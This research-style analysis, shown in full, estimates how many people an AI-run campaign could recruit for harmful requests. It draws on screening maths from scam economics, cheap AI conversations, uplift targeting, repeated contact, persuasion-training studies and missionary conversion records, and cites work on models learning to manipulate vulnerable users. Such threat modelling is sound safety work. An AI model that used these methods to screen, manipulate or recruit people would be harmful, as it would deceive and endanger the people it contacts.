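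The evidence on which of these matters more is thin. Canham, Fiore and colleagues (2019), in *The enduring mystery of the repeat Clickers*, argue that repeat clicking comes from personal traits, alone or combined with circumstances. The university data support a role for lasting differences, but these may include a person's job as well as their character. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, people who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop staff, clicked more than other employees, and they might click less if they changed jobs. Passing states are harder to detect in such data. If money troubles made somebody careless for six months, the resulting clicks could look as if each had caused the next.

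No one seems to have directly measured how much debt, grief or isolation raises the chance that a person will do what an AI asks. Until someone does, an estimate for a long campaign should cover both possibilities, which in the example differ by a factor of 12 in how many people are ever highly susceptible. States also add a risk that traits do not, because a recession or a disaster can put many people into the same state at once. A rate measured in an ordinary year could then be far too low.

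## Does screening for pliable people raise the yield?

If people differ in susceptibility, a campaign can save effort by screening, which means using easily collected early signals to pursue only those who seem likely to agree. Screening can't create recruits, and it usually misses some, but it can greatly reduce the number of people a campaign has to pursue for each one it gains. This reduction matters less when pursuing someone takes less effort, and AI has reduced that effort.

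In this section, a pliable person is someone who would become a recruit if a campaign pursued them. This is a simplification, because susceptibility is a matter of degree. Nobody knows how many people are pliable when the request is extreme.

### Why some fraudsters send implausible messages

Advance-fee fraudsters promise people a fortune and then ask for money to release it. Many claim to write from Nigeria, although the country is so closely associated with this fraud that the claim alone makes most readers suspicious. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites an online collection of such emails in which 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country.

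Herley's explanation is that sending the first email costs almost nothing, while corresponding with each person who answers takes a lot of work. Someone who replies several times and then recognises the fraud has taken up the fraudster's time without paying anything. An implausible opening puts off most of these people before they reply. A more believable email would probably attract more victims, but it would also attract so many people who never pay that the fraudster would earn less. Herley supports this explanation with a mathematical model but did not test different emails.

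The model's decision rule is to pursue a person if

chance that the person is pliable × gain from a recruit > cost of pursuit

Suppose pursuing one person costs an operator $20, an example figure from Herley, and a recruit is worth $1,000, an invented figure. Pursuing someone is then profitable only if they have more than a 2% chance of being pliable.

Under this rule, a fraudster pursues a much smaller share of pliable people when they are rare. Herley considers a fraudster whose scoring system ranks a random pliable person above a random other person 90% of the time, and whose net gain from a victim is nine times the cost of a failed attempt. If one person in 10 is pliable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the pliable people. If one in 100 is, it reaches only 34% of them, because finding the rest would require too many failed attempts on everyone else. The number of victims therefore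 falls by a factor of 24 when pliable people become 10 times rarer.

### Finding 100 people in a million

Suppose 100 people in a million are pliable. A campaign that pursued everybody would pursue 10,000 people for each pliable one. Now suppose a signal correctly flags 80% of pliable people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

0.80 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = about 10,080 people flagged

Only 80 of the people flagged are pliable, so even this accurate signal is wrong about more than 99% of them. But the campaign now pursues 126 people for each pliable one instead of 10,000.

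A second signal of the same quality, available only for people the first one flags, could reduce the number flagged much further. If its errors are independent of the first signal's, it leaves about 164 people, of whom 64 are pliable. But two signals often produce the same errors. Someone who is merely bored, for example, might seem keen by both measures. In the table, the second signal always catches 80% of the remaining pliable people, but the number of the first signal's false alarms that it repeats varies.

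| Screening | People pursued | Pliable people among them | Pursued per pliable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One signal | 10,080 | 80 | 126 |
| Two signals, independent errors | 164 | 64 | 2.6 |
| Two signals, 10% of false alarms repeated | 1,064 | 64 | 17 |
| Two signals, half of false alarms repeated | 5,064 | 64 | 79 |

If a campaign gains $1,000 from each pliable person and spends $20 on each person it pursues, it breaks even when one in 50 of the people pursued is pliable. Screening with two independent signals would make the campaign very profitable, but it would lose money if the second signal repeated half of the first signal's false alarms. Multiplying the error rates as if they were independent can therefore make a losing campaign look profitable.

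The table also shows that screening lowers the total number of recruits, from 100 to 64 with two signals. It raises the yield only when measured as recruits per pursuit, which matters when a campaign can't pursue everyone.

Signals this good may not exist. People flagged by the first signal are 79 times as likely as average to be pliable. In the university phishing tests, people who had clicked before were only 1.6 times as likely as average to click again, though that ratio could not have exceeded about eight.

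Herley also points out that an accurate classifier for pliable people might require hundreds of examples of them, but when they are rare, the fraudster needs an accurate classifier to find those examples. If 100 people per million are pliable, finding 200 by pursuing people at random would take two million pursuits, which would cost $40 million at $20 each.

### When a pursuit costs cents

Fraud has long depended on human labour, but AI can take over much of that work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters build a relationship before asking for money, rely heavily on coerced workers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), AI-written phishing emails succeeded about as often as a human expert's (54%) but took one minute of human time per target instead of 30.

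Whole conversations are now cheap too. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play both the sellers and the buyers in a common marketplace fraud. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. Because the buyers were AI models, the experiment is good evidence of what a conversation costs but not of how often people would pay.

Herley's model implies that a fraudster should pursue everyone, without screening, if following up costs nothing. If each follow-up costs a few cents, whether screening is worthwhile depends on the exact cost. The next table applies the decision rule to the two independent signals, again assuming a gain of $1,000 per recruit.

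| Cost of each pursuit | Most profitable screening | People pursued | Pliable people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Both signals | 164 | 64 |
| 5 cents | First signal only | 10,080 | 80 |
| 1.5 cents | None | 1,000,000 | 100 |

A person the first signal does not flag has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being pliable, so pursuing them brings in two cents on average. That is worth doing if it costs 1.5 cents per person, but not if it costs five.

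Cutting the cost by a factor of more than 1,000 raises the number of recruits by only about half, because the two signals already worked well. If the signals were poor, the campaign would not be worth running at $20 a pursuit and would recruit no one, but cheap conversation would raise the number of recruits to 100.

These prices cover only computing, which accounted for about five cents of the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation started through advertising. At $3.68 per conversation, a campaign would lose money pursuing unflagged people, who bring an average gain of two cents, but would still profit from flagged people, who bring about $7.90. Screening remains valuable, but only if it happens before the campaign pays to reach someone.

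Cheap computing also does not reduce the number of people who report being approached. If one in 10,000 of the people pursued made a report, a campaign without screening would find about one pliable person per report. Screening with the first signal would raise that to about 79.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models automated fraudsters who talk to a mixture of real victims and decoys, which are AI systems that pretend to be victims to learn which bank accounts receive the money. When the cost of conversation fell eightfold, fraudsters stopped abandoning suspicious conversations early, and the average conversation grew from 9.9 to 13.4 turns. Every simulated campaign ended because the fraudsters had used up their 50 bank accounts. They ran out sooner when conversation was cheaper, after 543 conversations instead of 758, because they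 stayed long enough to give more decoys their account details. The result depends partly on the assumption that fraudsters can't replace lost accounts, but it shows how another resource can limit a campaign even when conversation is almost free.

### Conversations as screens

When conversations take little effort, screening may move to a later stage instead of becoming unnecessary, because a conversation is itself a screen. Each reply is a new signal, and an operator can save the steps that use up limited resources for people whose replies are encouraging. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, that step is revealing a bank account. In recruitment, it could be anything that uses up human time, money or secrecy. Herley's rule then applies to that step, and the conversation screens people as the implausible email does.

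In principle, a long conversation can screen for pliable people very accurately. Suppose a pliable person is twice as likely as anyone else to give an encouraging reply. If replies are independent, each encouraging one doubles the odds that the person is pliable. If 1 in 10,000 people is pliable, it then takes 14 encouraging replies in a row to make a person more likely pliable than not. But replies from the same person are correlated. If a bored person who plays along for five replies will play along for all 14, the last nine add no information, and the chance that the person is pliable is still only about 1 in 300.

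Cheap conversation also weakens Herley's catch-22. At 1.5 cents each, the two million conversations needed to find 200 examples would cost $30,000 instead of $40 million. But the AI would still have to get that many people to talk, so collecting examples this way would be practical mainly for an AI that already had a very large number of users.

Defenders can make screening less accurate by adding decoys, as Herley suggested in 2012. Decoys do the most damage to the campaigns that screen best. Suppose 10,000 decoys join the million people and trigger both signals as often as pliable people do. A campaign that screens with two independent signals then pursues 103 targets for each pliable person instead of 2.6, while a campaign without screening pursues only 1% more targets.

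AI also makes decoys cheap. *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates that an automated decoy conversation with a phone fraudster costs $0.10 to $0.30. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, fraud stopped being profitable once decoys made up 55% to 60% of the fraudsters' contacts, though they present this threshold as a result of their assumptions, not a forecast.

### Who will agree, and whom will contact change?

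So far, a signal has counted as good if it picks out people who will agree, but some of them would have acted anyway. Uplift modelling estimates how much contact changes a person's chance of acting, which is their chance if contacted minus their chance if left alone.

The two kinds of prediction can lead a campaign to choose opposite groups. In the earlier example, a campaign that chose the people most likely to sign would pick the habitual signers and gain only 5 extra signatures per hundred conversations, because 90 in every hundred would have signed anyway. It would gain 15 per hundred by talking to everyone else instead.

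Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested this in an experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York. Reminders to renew applications for financial aid raised the share who applied early by 6.4 percentage points in the first year, from 37%. Choosing students with an intermediate chance of applying worked best. Choosing those least likely to apply, who might seem to need a reminder most, worked very poorly. Reminding the best half of the students would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, or one and a half times the benefit of reminding a random half.

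The threshold model explains this pattern. Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, show that if contact raises everyone's willingness by the same modest amount, it makes the most difference to people whose chance of acting unprompted is just under 50%. They compare it to pushing someone into a swimming pool, which makes little difference if the person is far from the edge or was already about to jump.

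They also analysed an advertising experiment with about 14 million users, in which seeing advertisements raised the share who visited a website from 3.8% to 4.9%. The table shows how many extra visits a campaign would gain by advertising to only 1% of users, depending on how those users were chosen.

| How the campaign chooses its 1% | Extra visits per 1,000 users in the population |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.11 |
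| Most likely to visit anyway | 0.29 |
| Chance of visiting closest to 50% | 0.61 |
| Largest predicted change, learned from a million users shown advertisements | About 1.7 |

Predicting whom contact would change worked about 15 times as well as choosing people at random. But when the campaign could reach half of all users, it was not detectably better than choosing those most likely to visit. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) gives a reason why simpler predictions can do as well or better. Outcomes are easier to predict than small effects, so an accurate prediction of who will act can be more useful than a noisy estimate of whom contact will change.

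The distinction matters less for the requests in threat models, because almost nobody would act without being asked. But this also means an operator can't learn whom to pursue by observing people who act unprompted, which is the easy source of data in the other examples.

The advertising result probably overstates how well screening for recruits could work, because website visits are common and the experiment was very large. If screening concentrated pliable people by the same factor of 15, the 10,000 top-ranked people in a million would include about 15 of the 100 who are pliable. A group of about the same size chosen using the hypothetical signal included 80.

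Contact can also push some people away. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reports that a model could distinguish people likely to respond positively to an advertising campaign from those likely to respond negatively. Avoiding the second group would help a campaign meant to change average opinion. It would help a campaign meant to find rare recruits mainly if people in that group were also more likely to report being approached.

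### Evidence on personalisation

An AI can also adapt its arguments to what it knows about a person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British participants. The models received a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it and, with some methods, nine further facts, such as age and party. Personalisation increased the average effect by 0.43 scale points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and by less than one point with every method. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

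Other studies have found larger effects. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information, was 81.7% more likely than human debaters to increase agreement. That figure combines the benefit of personal information with the AI's advantage over people. For written political messages, *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes an experiment in which targeted messages did up to 70% better than the best single message. But *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes from existing work that targeting rarely beats the best single message.

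Personalised messages can also persuade less well than generic ones if they are tailored to the wrong kind of person, as *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found for donation appeals. An AI that has to infer what a stranger is like would sometimes guess wrong, which may offset part of the benefit of guessing correctly.

Among studies of conversations, the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues deserve the most weight, because they compared the same kind of AI conversation with and without personal information in a very large sample. They are a good reason not to multiply an estimate of average persuasion by a large factor for personalisation. But they measured an average effect, which is weak evidence about rare recruits.

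## What do repeated and adaptive contacts add?

A success rate measured over one conversation per person leaves out three things an AI could do in a longer campaign. It could go back to people who refused (persistence), adjust to each person as it got to know them (adaptation within a relationship), and use the results of some conversations to improve others (learning across conversations).

### Asking the same person again

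Repeated attempts to recruit the same person are not independent, but the simplest way to allow for persistence treats them as if they were. Under that assumption, if everyone has a 1% chance of agreeing each time, ten attempts per person recruit almost 10% of people, as in the earlier calculation.

One reason is that a refusal is evidence that a person is less susceptible. In the uneven population, where 1% of people are highly susceptible, most of those people agree on the first try. The average chance of agreeing is 1% on that try, but only 0.5% among those who refuse it, and 0.3% after three refusals. The average falls because most of the highly susceptible people have already agreed, not because anyone has become harder to persuade.

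Contact can also change how likely someone is to agree later, because they may come to trust a familiar correspondent or get annoyed and block it. Suppose everyone starts with a 1% chance of agreeing, and each contact changes that chance by the same proportion.

| Change in the chance of agreeing after each contact | Share who agree within ten contacts |
|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 4.4% |
| Stays the same | 9.6% |
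| Rises by a quarter | 29% |

A one-conversation experiment would find 1% in all three cases, although the final numbers of recruits differ by a factor of more than six.

Trust can grow over repeated conversations only if people keep taking part. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) asked Italian adults from a survey panel to have one conversation a week with an AI for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 (31%) completed all four. The researchers published the conversations as a dataset, but everyone was assigned four, so there is no comparison group assigned only one.

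*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares people who talked to an AI repeatedly over a month with 1,506 people who talked to it once. The month-long work involved about 3,500 people, according to Gausen's talk on UK AI Security Institute research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. Participants came to enjoy the AI less but sought its company more. Fatigue and attachment can therefore grow together, so it is hard to guess whether a tenth contact would help or hurt recruitment.

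Gausen says that influence accumulates over repeated exposure. The findings support this for attachment, but they don't show that attached people would do more for the AI. For persuasion, there is some evidence against it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that two months of covert arguments had a much smaller effect than one open conversation.

### A week of messages and one request

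*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports the closest thing to a recruitment experiment with repeated contact. The researchers tested whether an AI could do the work of romance-baiting fraudsters. They told participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed a week-long plan based on fraudsters' own playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

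On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app. The AI got 46% of participants to do so, and the human partners got 18%.

Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about 10 people for the AI and 4 for the human partners. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human partners. The paper calls the difference significant, but because each participant had both partners, its significance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, a two-sided exact test gives a 3% probability of a difference at least this large by chance. If only three did, the probability is 7%, and if none did, it is 18%.

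The comparison has other weaknesses. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so one app may have been more appealing. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study. Counting them as refusals would lower the AI's rate from 46% to 31%.

The experiment compares an AI with people after a week of contact. Its biggest gap for estimating the effect of persistence is that nobody received the request on the first day, so it doesn't compare a week of contact with a single conversation. If 40% of participants would have installed an app for a friendly stranger on day one, the week added very little, but if 2% would have, the week accounts for almost all of the installations.

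Fraudsters' behaviour is indirect evidence that repeated contact works better than a single request. Researchers mapped one division of about 300 people at a scam company in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. A criminal business would be unlikely to assign so many people to this if asking for money on the first day worked as well. However, this evidence is about requests for large sums, made to people the fraudsters had already screened.

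### Small requests before larger ones

A persistent campaign can also change what it asks for. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one, even when somebody else made the second request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. The door-in-the-face technique starts with a large request that most people refuse and follows it with a smaller one.

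*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that both techniques had small effects "even under optimal conditions". The correlation with compliance was 0.17 for starting small and 0.15 for starting large. If about half of people agree overall, a correlation of 0.17 means 58.5% agree when the technique is used and 41.5% agree when it isn't.

Effects on what people do are smaller than effects on what they say. For door-in-the-face, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found a correlation of 0.126 with saying yes and 0.052 with carrying out the request, the latter indistinguishable from zero. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reported correlations of 0.14 and 0.08, respectively. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a difference of at most 8 percentage points.

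None of these figures carries over easily to rare requests. Suppose 1% of people would agree to a request made on its own. A correlation of 0.17 would then mean that about 8% agree if a smaller request comes first. In the threshold model with normally distributed willingness, going from 41.5% to 58.5% takes a shift of 0.43 standard deviations, and the same shift raises 1% to only 2.9%. The meta-analyses can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

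According to the 1984 meta-analysis, both techniques need a prosocial topic, such as helping a charity, so an AI with a harmful goal would probably have to lie about its purpose. In the same analysis, foot-in-the-door worked equally well whatever the delay between requests. But *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites research in which too short a delay produced resistance.

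An AI can also escalate its requests within one conversation. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to seek small commitments first and build up to the signature. This raised signing by 20.6 percentage points, slightly more than the average of 19.7 points across all the approaches they tested.

In a real campaign, a sequence of requests can easily look more effective than it is, because people who agree to a second request may have been compliant from the start. The same is true of people who repeatedly click on phishing emails. Experimenters avoid attributing this existing compliance to the first request by randomly choosing who receives that request.

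### Does getting to know someone help?

Adaptation within a relationship means using what a person said earlier to choose what to say next. Any conversation allows some of this. In experiments with 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. Responding to the person probably explains part of this advantage, but a conversation also contains more text and more claims than a short message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

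In the week-long study, the AI kept a summary of each day's conversation and used it in later ones. Participants called it a good listener and sent it most of their messages. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, they accepted a simple excuse. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that attention may matter more than accurate memory.

Personalisation had a small benefit in the larger experiments, less than half a scale point. This gives some reason to expect modest gains from adaptation, but not a strong one, because those models received a few facts about a participant in advance, and a month of conversation could reveal much more. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing an AI that remembered earlier conversations with the same AI without its memory.

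### How fast could a campaign learn?

Learning across conversations does not depend on knowing any one person well. An operator could run two versions of a conversation with different people, see which produces more recruits, and switch every later conversation to the better version. A human organisation would have to retrain its staff, but an AI could make the change everywhere at once. The campaign then works as a large experiment, and the usual formula for the size of an experiment applies:

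people per version ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' success rates. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from 1% takes about 2,300 people per version, while distinguishing 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes about 235,000.

In both cases, the two versions together produce about 70 recruits before the test ends, so a campaign that needed only ten helpers would have them before the results showed which version worked better.

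For the rarer outcome, the test would need about 470,000 conversations, which would cost about $1.7 million at the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid. If one contact in a hundred led to a conversation, the operator would have to contact 47 million people, and if one in 10,000 of them reported the approach, there would be 4,700 reports. Detecting a smaller difference would take even longer. Distinguishing 1.5 recruits per 10,000 from 1, which is proportionally about the gap between the best and worst instructions in the petition experiments, would take about 785,000 people per version.

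An operator could use whichever version was ahead, without waiting for the certainty a scientific paper needs. Suppose two versions produce 2 recruits and 1 recruit per 10,000 conversations on average. After 10,000 conversations with each, the better version would be ahead about 61% of the time, tied 21% of the time and behind 18% of the time. Choosing the leader, and tossing a coin after a tie, would pick the better version about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimising this way would still be slow, because each such comparison takes 20,000 conversations.

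### Learning from replies instead of recruits

An operator could learn faster by measuring a proxy, such as replies, that is more common than recruitment and that they hope correlates with it. If about one person in a hundred replies, the operator needs only 2,300 contacts per version to find out which of two openings gets twice as many replies.

The opening that gets more replies may not produce more recruits, because it may attract people who enjoy talking but would never act. For example, in Herley's account of implausible scam emails, a more believable email would get more replies but earn the fraudster less.

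How much a proxy helps depends on how closely it tracks the real outcome across versions. If both vary roughly along normal curves, choosing the version with the best proxy gives, on average, a gain equal to

correlation × gain from choosing by the real outcome

In the petition experiments, opinion and signing were only weakly correlated (0.05 and 0.18). Taken at face value, these correlations mean that an operator who chose a version by its effect on opinion would get only 5% or 18% of the possible improvement in signatures.

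Simulated people are another convenient proxy for real ones because an AI can practise on them for cents. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score, to make a small model more persuasive. The improvement carried over to models not used in its training, but all the listeners were AI models. Gausen notes that automated tests can show whether a model produces persuasive arguments, but not how people would respond to them.

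### The best of many noisy results

When an operator tests many versions, the best result also tends to overstate that version's true success rate. Suppose an operator tries 20 versions on 1,000 people each, and every version has a true success rate of 1%. The average version produces 10 successes, but by chance the best one typically produces about 16. It looks 60% better than average, but that advantage disappears with new people.

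Hackenburg and colleagues had to allow for chance results when they checked whether any individual human could match the AI. They had 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were (the coached debaters had two each). Tested one at a time, three were significantly higher than the AI's effect. But if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 estimates would have passed that test by chance, so these three are no sign that anybody was better than the AI.

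The remedy is to test the apparent winners again on new people, which takes more conversations. The tournament that selected human persuaders for the same study did this over four rounds, with 9,475 conversations. The winners later persuaded better than ordinary participants, although they also had more practice and better pay.

### Training a model to persuade

A developer can also use the results of earlier conversations to train the AI. The best evidence on what this achieves comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with 76,977 people. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI that predicted how far each possible reply would move a participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In another test, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive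 conversations.

| Method | Added effect on opinion, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating successful conversations, with open models | 0.26 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |

The reward model raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So training could make cheap models about as persuasive as expensive ones. The reward model helped the leading models much less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice. The researchers think a reward model could do better if it also chose between overall strategies.

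For open models, the reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that makes more and more claims may run out of reliable facts.

The researchers also estimated how far the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, personalisation and training could move opinion. They picked the best combination in one part of the data and measured its effect in another (cross-fitting), so that lucky results wouldn't inflate the estimate. The best combination moved opinion by 15.9 points, 69% more than the average of 9.4.

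This kind of training would be much harder when recruits are rare. The reward model had a change in opinion to learn from in each of the 56,283 conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 produced a recruit, that many conversations would produce only five or six.

Later findings differ on which kind of training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small model in three stages and had 835 people read texts about ten political issues. The first stage, on conspiracy websites, stopped the model from refusing to write persuasively. The second, on examples of persuasive arguments, increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. The third, which taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03.

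Imitation therefore worked in this study but not in the larger one. The two are hard to compare, because Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts instead of conversations. Their study was also fairly small, with about 167 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the third stage runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so that stage may have helped somewhat. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, which suggests the set-up was not very good at detecting persuasion.

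The training result most relevant to rare recruits is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. The models both learned across conversations and adapted to the individual, and the manipulation could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users. But 2% is 200 times as common as 1 in 10,000, and real people may not reveal their vulnerability as clearly as simulated ones.

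### Measured gains and guesses

Of the three possible advantages, only learning across conversations has strong direct evidence from studies of people, and the measured gains are moderate. The best combination was about 1.7 times as effective as the average one at changing opinions, and the best instructions were about 1.2 times as effective as the average at getting people to sign petitions. Applying either factor to demanding requests that people rarely accept is an inference, because a campaign would have few successes to learn from.

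Direct evidence on persistence shows that one request can affect the response to the next, but most of it comes from experiments in which humans made the requests. The claim that weeks of contact with an AI would produce many more recruits than one conversation is still an inference, as is nearly every claim about adaptation within a relationship.

A fairly small experiment could improve on this. Researchers could repeat the week-long study, but with half of the participants receiving the harmless request on the first day and the other half on the seventh. Detecting a rise from 30% to 46% would take about 140 people in each group. Researchers could also erase the AI's memory every night for some participants to measure how much it gains from knowing them.

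## What happened in real recruitment efforts?

Missionaries and intelligence services have tried to recruit large numbers of strangers, and some recorded their results. These records are a useful check on estimates extrapolated from experiments, because the recruits gave up their time or risked their freedom. But most give either the number of people approached or the number recruited, not both.

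### Weekends with the Unification Church

The Unification Church is a religious movement founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s, many people in the West believed that it brainwashed recruits at residential workshops. Full-time members gave up careers to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street, and were prepared to marry someone they had never met.

Two researchers counted how many workshop guests joined. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) is a study of American workshops that ran for up to 21 days. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) looks back on a study of more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. The figures for how long the London recruits stayed come from *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book.

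| Stage | United States (Galanter) | London (Barker) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential recruits | 104 | Over 1,000 |
| Continued after the first two days | 29% | Not given |
| Joined | 9% | 10% |
| Full-time members two years later | Not given | 4% |

Galanter's 9% is only about nine people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 16%, but it agrees with Barker's much larger study, which makes it more credible. Neither study had a control group, but hardly anyone would become a full-time member of an obscure church without contact, so the share who joined should be close to the persuasion rate.

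About six in ten of the London recruits had left within two years. This turnover makes it easy to confuse the number of people a campaign has recruited with the number it can call on. Barker once said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, and an opponent of the church protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right. If 100 people join a group every year and stay for a year on average, it has about 100 members at any time, but 500 people will have joined after five years.

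The 10% is also a share of people who had already agreed to give up a weekend. Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a summary of Barker's book that covers everyone who visited one of the church's centres at least once. Fewer than one in 200 of them were still members two years later. The summary is second-hand and rounds other figures loosely, so it is only a rough guide. Counting from a first visit instead of a workshop lowers the long-term yield by a factor of about eight, from 4% to less than 0.5%.

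Galanter also compared the people who joined with those who dropped out late. The two groups accepted the church's beliefs equally and felt equally close to its members, but those who joined had weaker personal ties outside it. Only about nine people joined and about 21 dropped out late, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the petition experiments, in which changes in opinion did not predict well who would act.

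### Friends and strangers

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, keeps detailed records of its missionaries' work. In 1980, the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge published an analysis of the records for Washington State in 1976 and 1977. *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (Everton, 2013) gives their results.

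| How missionaries met the person | Share of contacts who converted |
|---|---|
| Going door to door | 0.1% |
| Referral by a church member, without naming the member | 7% |
| Referral by a church member, naming the member | 8% |
| Meeting in the home of a friend or relative who belonged to the church | About 50% |

The success rate in a friend's home was about 500 times the rate at the door. That ratio doesn't show how much a friend raises a given person's chance of converting, because missionaries often become involved only after friends or relatives have made somebody seriously interested (Stark 1998, *The Basis of Mormon Success*). If only one in 50 of a member's friends ever agreed to meet missionaries in the member's home, the success rate among all the friends would be 1%, or ten times the rate at the door.

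Comparing the two kinds of referral helps separate the effect of trust in a friend from the effect of the friend's choice of whom to suggest. When missionaries didn't name the friend, trust in that friend could hardly have influenced the person, yet 7% converted. Naming the friend raised this to only 8%. So most of the advantage of a referral over a cold call probably came from members screening for people who were already likely to be interested.

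Friendship seems to matter in other movements too. When a missionary brought the Unification Church to California, her public talks won no converts, and the first three people to join were close friends. Everton also cites a finding that 83% of people who joined what one researcher calls the global Salafi jihad did so through a social tie. But this is a share of recruits, so it doesn't measure how likely people with such ties are to join. If nearly all recruiting happens among friends, nearly all recruits will have joined through friends, even if strangers would have been just as willing.

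Lewis (2014), in *Social Networks and Conversion*, disputes the general rule. Data on several new religions show that social networks are not always the main way converts first encounter a group, and that recruitment patterns change as a movement develops. The Hare Krishnas, for example, required members to cut their outside ties, so they had to recruit in public places. Everton thinks this is why they remained small.

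### An AI that starts as a stranger

An AI that contacts people who have never used it is like a missionary going door to door. At a conversion rate of 0.1%, a million contacts would produce 1,000 converts, close to the earlier estimate of 1,280 petition signatures per million contacts at a 1% engagement rate.

The two numbers are surprisingly close, given that joining a church takes far more commitment than signing a petition. One reason may be that converts had many conversations with missionaries, while the petition estimate is for a single conversation. Converts also gained a community and a faith they valued, whereas an AI's recruits might get nothing comparable and could face prison. The missionary rate is therefore better evidence about demanding requests in general than about dangerous ones.

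The missionary rate counts every door knocked on, including those where no conversation followed, so there is no need to multiply it by a separate engagement rate. If one door in a hundred led to a real conversation, about the same as the response rate to unsolicited political messages, then 10% of those conversations would have led to a conversion.

An AI could also spread through its recruits' friends. Suppose every recruit introduced five people and 8% of them joined. Each recruit would bring in 0.4 more, who would bring in 0.16 more, and so on:

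1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) = about 1.67

A thousand recruits from cold contact would become about 1,670. If recruits made more than 12.5 introductions each, every round of recruits would be larger than the last until they ran out of friends who had not already heard the request. If the request were harmful, each introduction would also be another chance for somebody to report it.

Even very successful movements have grown slowly compared with software. According to Stark's figures, the Latter-day Saints grew by 22% to 50% in every five-year period from 1950 to 1995, or roughly 4% to 8% a year, including children born to members. The church had 48,567 missionaries in 1994, and in the early 1990s it grew in total by about seven members a year per missionary. An AI could hold far more than 48,567 conversations at once, but its recruits would need as long as anyone else to win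 over their friends.

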